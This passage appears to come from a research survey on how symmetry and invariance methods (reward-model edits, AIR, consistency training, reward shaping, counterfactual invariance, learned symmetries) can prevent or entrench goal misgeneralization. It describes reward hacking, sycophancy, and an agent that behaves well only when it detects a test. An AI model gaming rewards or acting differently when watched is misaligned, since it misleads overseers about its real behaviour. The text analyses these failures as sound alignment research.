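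*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model itself. Many reward models compute their score as r = w·h, where h is the internal representation of the answer and w is a list of learned weights. HARVE finds directions in h that distinguish good answers from matched ones that game the score, and removes the part of w that lies along them. Moving h in those directions then leaves r exactly unchanged, so the invariance is built in, but it covers only the directions HARVE found. In its test of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns, eight reward models failed severely on some patterns, and the edit made them more robust.

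Removing a direction can also backfire. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identified a direction for agreeing with the user's suggested answer and removed it from several reward models. The table below shows how often a wrong suggestion led an otherwise correct reward model to favor the wrong answer.

| Reward model and question set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% | 17.7% |
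| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% |

### Invariance across contexts and subjects

Some recent work applies objectives from the IRM family to language models. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats different presentations of the same request as training environments. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice version, but training on an open-ended version relies on another model's judgement, which is easier to game.

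They started from V-REx, which penalizes differences in average loss between environments. Suppose the model fails on 10% of the multiple-choice versions and 50% of the open-ended ones. The penalty vanishes if the open-ended failures fall to 10%, but also if the multiple-choice failures rise to 50%. Their method, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), blocks the second route by holding the reliable version's loss fixed:

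penalty = Σ (R_c − R_anchor)², summed over the open-ended versions c, with R_anchor treated as a constant

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with each of the two penalties. The table gives the share of test cases in which the model handled every version correctly. The test versions came from different models and procedures than the training versions.

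| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

V-REx did damage where the open-ended reward was unreliable, but did little damage where a program could check most answers. In a separate stress test, Wang and colleagues rewarded open-ended answers merely for containing phrases such as "I am sorry". Ordinary training produced a model that earned this reward without being safe, while AIR recovered much of the safe behaviour. This success is substantial and extends beyond the exact wordings used in training, but AIR relied on a good reward from another format to correct the bad one. If the multiple-choice questions had also failed to separate the intended goal from a proxy, AIR would have pulled the open-ended answers towards that proxy.

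Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, look for disagreement between gradients instead of losses. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's worked solutions. They had a large model rewrite each problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science with its logical structure intact. For each weight d, their method multiplies the average gradient by

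M_d = exp(−τV_d)

where V_d is the variance of that weight's gradient across the four subjects and τ is 0.5. If the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the variance is zero and the update keeps its full size. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to 0.14.

On four reasoning benchmarks, accuracy on unfamiliar problems averaged 63.8% with ordinary training, 66.7% with IRM, 67.3% with V-REx and 77.0% with gradient alignment. In an ablation on three of the benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues found that training on one subject scored 12.6 points below the full method, while training on all four subjects and averaging the gradients scored only 4.1 points below it. About two thirds of the improvement over single-subject training therefore came from the rewritten problems, which are augmented data, and did not need the mask. All of these scores measure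 reasoning skill. A shortcut that worked equally well in all four subjects would produce agreeing gradients, so the mask would not block it.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) writes out IRM for a model that predicts one token at a time, with types of reasoning error as the environments. It uses the formula to interpret the benefit of training on wrong solutions and does not test IRM as a training method.

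### Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal

The case for optimism is that training examples are easy to produce and the benefits can extend beyond the cues used in training. A language model can produce thousands of rewordings in an afternoon, and BCT needs no correct answers. Models trained to resist one kind of hint also resisted several others, and penalizing reward models for scoring paraphrases differently made their scores steadier under typos and formatting changes. Invariance training may therefore give some protection against misleading cues that the designer failed to list.

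But these losses mostly compare a model's outputs with its own outputs on edited inputs. By the exclusion criterion, they don't rule out a proxy that the edits leave unchanged. For example, if the edits change only the background colour in CoinRun, an agent that always runs right is already perfectly consistent.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, provide evidence that the danger is practical. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show particular faults, then applied seven consistency methods. For ACT and BCT, the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, was:

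| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a spurious feature of restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The last row comes close to a test of goal misgeneralization. In the fine-tuning data, users proposed a greatest common divisor, such as 7 for 56 and 21, and the model confirmed it. Every proposal was correct, so checking the answer and agreeing with the user led to the same reply. When users later proposed wrong answers, the models confirmed those too. ACT then increased agreement with wrong answers in 18 of 20 runs. BCT did so in 13 of 20, which could be chance. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this behavior counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is also capable of finding the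 divisor, which the rate of agreement does not measure.

Irpan and colleagues had used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their own starting models, which were already sycophantic and so often produced sycophantic answers as training targets. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions.

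They also suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic faults and reinforces consistent ones. Exploits of the scoring varied between models about ten times as much as sycophantic replies did. The explanation is incomplete, because retraining models on their own answers also reduced the exploits somewhat. If it is right, though, consistency training would tend to reinforce a misgeneralized goal. An agent that competently pursues a proxy across many situations is consistent by definition, so its fault would resemble sycophancy more than scattered exploits.

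Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid this in the jailbreak experiments, they kept only prompts where the model had refused the clean version of a harmful request. This filter works when someone can recognize a bad response to a clean prompt, but it misses any proxy that agrees with the true goal on all the clean prompts, so it would have passed the models that learned to confirm correct divisors.

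## Which symmetries of a goal can be written down

Built-in symmetry, data augmentation and consistency training all need someone to decide which changes to a situation should make no difference to the goal. Four questions help a designer judge a proposed symmetry before training:

1. Does the true goal respect it exactly? An approximate symmetry may help a model predict, but one exception can be the case where the wrong goal does harm.
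2. Can the designer generate the transformed situations, with the right action and reward for each?
3. Does a likely proxy break the symmetry? By the exclusion criterion, a proxy that respects it survives.
4. Could the designer know about the symmetry without already knowing the proxy? A designer who has already identified the proxy can often make distinguishing levels instead.

The table applies these questions to six candidates. Its second and third columns answer the question about exactness, which depends on the task.

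| Change | Goal that respects it | Goal that does not | Can the designer generate it? | Proxy it breaks | Knowable without the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or shifting a scene | Pick up a cup | Point a solar panel south | Yes in a simulator, hard with camera images | "Go to the top left" | Usually, from the physics |
| Swapping identical objects or agents | Keep every warehouse robot charged | Deliver look-alike parcels to their own addresses | Yes, exactly | "Keep robot 1 charged" | Yes |
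| Recolouring | Reach a line of any colour | Stop at a red light | Yes in a simulator, mostly in photographs | "Go to yellow things" | Only partly |
| Rewording a request | Add two numbers | Correct a sentence's grammar | Only approximately | "Refuse if the word 'kill' appears" | Yes, in broad terms |
| Swapping names or groups of people | Mark an exam | Decide who needs a prostate check | Names yes, groups only partly | "Favour familiar names" | Yes, from law or ethics |
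| Moving from a test to real use | Keep a password secret | Call an ambulance, which would be wrong in a drill | No | "Behave well when someone is checking" | Yes |

### Scenes, objects and colours

Rotation has an exact formula, but a designer may still be unable to apply it. When a drawer turns in front of a fixed camera, its new appearance depends on the viewpoint and the shape of the scene, so rotating the picture gives the wrong result. The direction the robot must pull also changes. In *MIRROR*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to learn both changes together from 100,000 recorded steps per task. The designer chooses the symmetry group, and the network learns how it acts on images and commands. Across four simulated tasks, robots that imitated recorded behaviour succeeded 85.1% of the time with the learned transformations and 80.5% without them. This is a gain in skill,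 but the experiment included no proxy goal, so it did not test whether the transformations prevent goal misgeneralization.

Swapping identical objects is easier, because a program only has to exchange their labels. If robot 1 always had the low battery in training, a system could learn a goal that concerns robot 1 alone, and this symmetry rules that goal out. It still allows a preference for a kind of object. In Keys and Chests, swapping two identical keys leaves the goal "collect keys" unchanged.

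Some important features of a task have no symmetry. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, point out that irreversible actions do not form groups, and argue that an agent's representation loses important information if it includes only actions that do. An agent can undo a step right by stepping left, but it cannot undo breaking a vase. A designer can still use the symmetry of rotating the whole room, vase included, but exchanging "whole" and "broken" would not preserve the dynamics, since whole vases can break and broken ones do not mend. No symmetry of the task therefore relates the two states, so symmetries cannot show which one the designer prefers.

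Recolouring is easy to do, but a designer will only think of it after suspecting that colour might mislead the agent. The symmetry can also be limited to certain objects. A driving agent should ignore the colour of other cars but respond to the colour of traffic lights, so the designer has to specify which objects can be recoloured.

### Wording, people and tests

A paraphrase can shift the meaning of a request, and a person or another model has to judge whether it has. Invariance to paraphrase also fails whenever the task is about the wording, as in translation or proofreading.

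Swapping the name in a job application is easy, but changing the applicant's group, such as gender, is harder because group membership may have influenced other parts of the text. For example, replacing "she" with "he" leaves a women's college in the list of qualifications. An editor who removes the college has to decide what the applicant would have done instead, and the original application doesn't contain that information.

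Making an agent behave the same in tests and in real use would rule out one of the most worrying proxies, the goal "behave well when someone is checking". A designer can want this symmetry without having observed the proxy, but generating it is difficult because anything the designer builds to imitate real use is another test. The designer can remove obvious cues, such as file names that contain the word "test", and train the agent to behave the same with and without them. But an agent that recognizes both versions as tests can pass that training while still pursuing the proxy.

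### When two rewards are equivalent

Reward functions also have symmetries, which can be written as exact formulas. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. These extra rewards can easily change the best behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle on a path with four positions. Each step costs 1 point, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step right, towards the goal, a step right earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so the bicycle gains a point for every round trip and does best by never reaching the goal.

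Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is again the discount factor. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, with no discounting (γ = 1). A step right still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now costs 1 + 3 = 4. The totals from the first position are:

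| Route | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 |
| One step right, one step back, then to the goal | 97 − 2 = 95 | 106 + 2 − 4 = 104 |

Both totals rise by 9, so the direct route remains 2 points better. In general, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the only other change that is safe without further assumptions about the task is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

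Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change that keeps the best behaviour the same when the task is fixed. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ gives the value of each state under the new reward. The condition means that every action that was optimal still attains the full value, and every other action falls short.

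These symmetries cannot help a designer choose between getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. Shaping a reward for either goal produces another reward for the same goal. If the two goals have different optimal policies in some level, no change that preserves optimal policies there can turn one goal's reward into the other's. If they have the same optimal policies in every training level, the two rewards are equivalent in training, so training cannot separate them.

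Skalse and colleagues also show that rewards that are equivalent under one set of dynamics can differ under another. Suppose a move leads to one of two squares with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 points for the first square and 0 for the second, and another gives 1 and 3. Both give 2 on average, so they rank the agent's options identically. If the move later always leads to the first square, the first function gives 4 and the second gives 1. They prove that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward that was equivalent in training can have any expected value. The result depends on rewards that vary with the next state. They suggest learning rewards from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

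The guarantee about shaping applies to optimal policies, which training may not find. If a designer used progress to the right as the potential in CoinRun, the optimal policies would stay the same, even in levels where the coin is not at the right end. But the agent would receive reward for each step to the right, which might make the proxy of moving right easier to learn.

### A general form of "this should not matter"

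Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply a definition that needs neither a formula for the transformation nor a way to reverse it. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, such as a colour or a name. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

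f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Usually only one of the two inputs exists, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a designer can check in ordinary data, as long as the data include Z. The right condition depends on how the data arose.

Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and the film's genre should not affect the prediction. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. If 80% of comedies in the data have good ratings but only 40% of horror films do, a perfect predictor will reproduce that difference, and a penalty on the difference would force it to make mistakes. The correct condition is that predictions must not depend on genre among films with the same true rating. This is written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where f(X) is the prediction from the review text X, Z is the genre, and Y is the true rating.

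Suppose a model should predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, without regard to the review's sentiment, Z. The text is written before the votes and influences them. Suppose also that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are well written, but most positive reviews are of books, whose buyers vote more generously. A predictor that uses only writing quality rates half of each group as helpful, so predictions should be independent of sentiment overall, or f(X) ⊥ Z.

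The condition for film ratings would be wrong here. Suppose 90% of well-written and 70% of badly written positive reviews receive helpful votes, and the figures for negative reviews are 50% and 30%. Among the helpful reviews, about 56% of the positive ones and 63% of the negative ones are well written. A predictor that correctly used only quality would therefore fail a test that compared positive and negative reviews among the helpful ones. If the link between sentiment and votes instead came from how someone selected the reviews, the condition for film ratings could be right.

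Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. In one test, they altered common words such as "the" in clothing reviews to add a meaningless signal that correlated with the score. With the correct penalty, changing the signal altered as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the wrong penalty, it altered at least 2.8%, and accuracy fell. In another test, the model was trained on unaltered reviews to predict whether a product was clothing. The wrong penalty made it more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty. These results concern the stability of predictions. The correct condition is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it.

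Neither condition could identify the goal in the dish maze. Let Z be the position of the dish, which should not matter, and let Y be the position of the cheese. In training the two positions are always the same. Once the cheese's position is fixed, the dish's position cannot vary, so every policy satisfies the condition for film ratings. Under the condition for helpful votes, the mouse could not respond to the dish's position, and therefore could not respond to the cheese's position either. A designer can thus define the right invariance precisely and still have no data to enforce it.

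### Learning the symmetry from data

If designers cannot always specify a symmetry, a model might discover it. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, which learns how widely to transform its inputs while it learns the task. For rotations, it draws angles at random from −θ to θ and adjusts θ along with the network's weights w to minimize

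E[loss of f_w on the transformed input] + λR(θ)

The term R(θ) becomes smaller as the range of transformations widens, so the range grows until widening it further raises the training loss. Augerino found nearly the right range in three tests. It learned full rotation for digits at random angles and a partial range for game characters whose labels depended on whether they were upright. When the label was the angle of a photographed face, the range shrank to 0.003 radians.

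When the correct range of a transformation was limited, the training data included examples that penalized a wider range. Augerino learns not to rotate a 6 into a 9 only because the data include 9s. Suppose a designer uses Augerino to learn which colour changes to traffic lights are irrelevant, but every light in the training drives is green. The correct action is always "go", so changing the lights to red never raises the loss. Augerino would learn that the colour of a traffic light is irrelevant, even though the true goal depends on it.

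The method could go wrong in the same way on CoinRun. Suppose the available transformations include painting the coin somewhere else in the picture while keeping the recorded action. A network that always runs right would still predict every action well, so the range would grow until the coin's position no longer mattered, and the method would have learned the invariance of the proxy.

In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) make this kind of inference deliberately. Their method imposes every symmetry on a given list unless the training data contradict it. They assume that whoever collected the data varied the things that matter, so they treat a feature's lack of variation as evidence that it is irrelevant. This assumption is reasonable for a photo collection in which almost every animal stands upright, but poor for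 goal misgeneralization, which often arises because a designer did not think to vary something important, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee. It proves that an algorithm can, with high probability, recover an unknown symmetry group from data in a reasonable time if that group is a large enough part of a known finite group. For functions built from finitely many features, the algorithm needs essentially no more data than a learner that knew the symmetry from the start. But the theorem assumes that inputs come uniformly from the whole space of possibilities, or from a distribution with bounded density. Such data would include coins in many different places, so ordinary training would already have levels that penalize running past them.

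Liu and colleagues' robot method also needs variation in the data, because it trains the transformations to produce steps that are hard to tell from recorded ones. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, a transformation that moves it to another corner is easy to detect. The method would therefore tend to reject the rotation that exposes the proxy "go top-left".

A learned symmetry can also be applied too uniformly. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) notes that different classes can need different invariances, while Augerino applies the same range of transformations to every input. This would be a problem for the driving agent, which should ignore the colour of cars but not the colour of traffic lights.

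Designers can sometimes tell that a method has invented a symmetry because its results vary from run to run. *LieAugmenter* (2025) reports that two earlier methods, Augerino+ and LieGAN, learned arbitrary, noisy transformations from artificial data with no continuous symmetry. Comparing runs is less likely to catch a symmetry that appears only because the data is missing cases. For example, if every traffic light in the training data is green, every run can learn to ignore colour.

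A network that has learned a correct symmetry only from examples may not preserve it on new kinds of input. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compared a small network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry to one trained on rotated digits. The two had similar accuracy, at 94.6% and 94.0%. They then measured whether each network relied on the same parts of a digit at every angle, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The network with built-in symmetry scored 1.00. The one trained on rotated digits scored 0.17 because it had learned separate features for each orientation, and its invariance broke down quickly when the inputs changed. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that learned invariance carries over mildly to out-of-distribution data, but suggests that built-in symmetry may be safer where invariance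 is critical.

### Impartiality and the rest of human values

Some moral requirements have an exact symmetric form. Suppose an outcome gives n people welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, and W scores the outcome. W is impartial between persons if, for every reordering π of the people,

W(u_π(1), …, u_π(n)) = W(u₁, …, uₙ)

An outcome in which Ann has 10 and Bob has 2 must then score the same as one in which Ann has 2 and Bob has 10. This symmetry does well on the four questions. It is exact wherever impartiality is the right standard, a program can reorder a list of welfare levels, and the reason for it comes from ethics, not from knowledge of a particular proxy. It also rules out favouring any individual, including people nobody thought to check. People who hope to build human values into AI systems can cite it as a part of morality that engineers can state precisely and enforce.

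The formula is less definite for a real decision, because the symmetry does not determine what moves when two people trade places, so the designer has to decide. If two patients swap names but keep their illnesses, each should get the same treatment as before, but if they also swap illnesses, they should swap treatments too. Parents usually have special duties to their own children. A rule that lets parents favour their own child passes the test if two children trade places and their family ties move with them, but it fails if the ties stay where they were.

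Fairness between groups has the same difficulty. Veitch and colleagues observe that counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Depending on how the data arose, counterfactual fairness implies that prediction rates are equal across groups, either overall or among people with the same true outcome. These two standards usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues suggest that counterfactual fairness could be used to choose between them, but leave open whether that is ethically sound.

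Even when everyone agrees on what to swap, impartiality leaves most of a goal open. Suppose one outcome gives two people 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. A rule that maximizes total welfare prefers the first, 12 to 10. A rule that maximizes the welfare of the worse-off person prefers the second, 5 to 2. A malicious rule that minimizes total welfare also prefers the second. All three rules are impartial, so reordering the people never distinguishes them. A designer has to judge cases such as this one, and even this case doesn't distinguish concern for the worse-off from malice. Comparing 6 each with 5 each would, because the rule that favors the worse-off person prefers 6 each and the malicious rule prefers 5 each.
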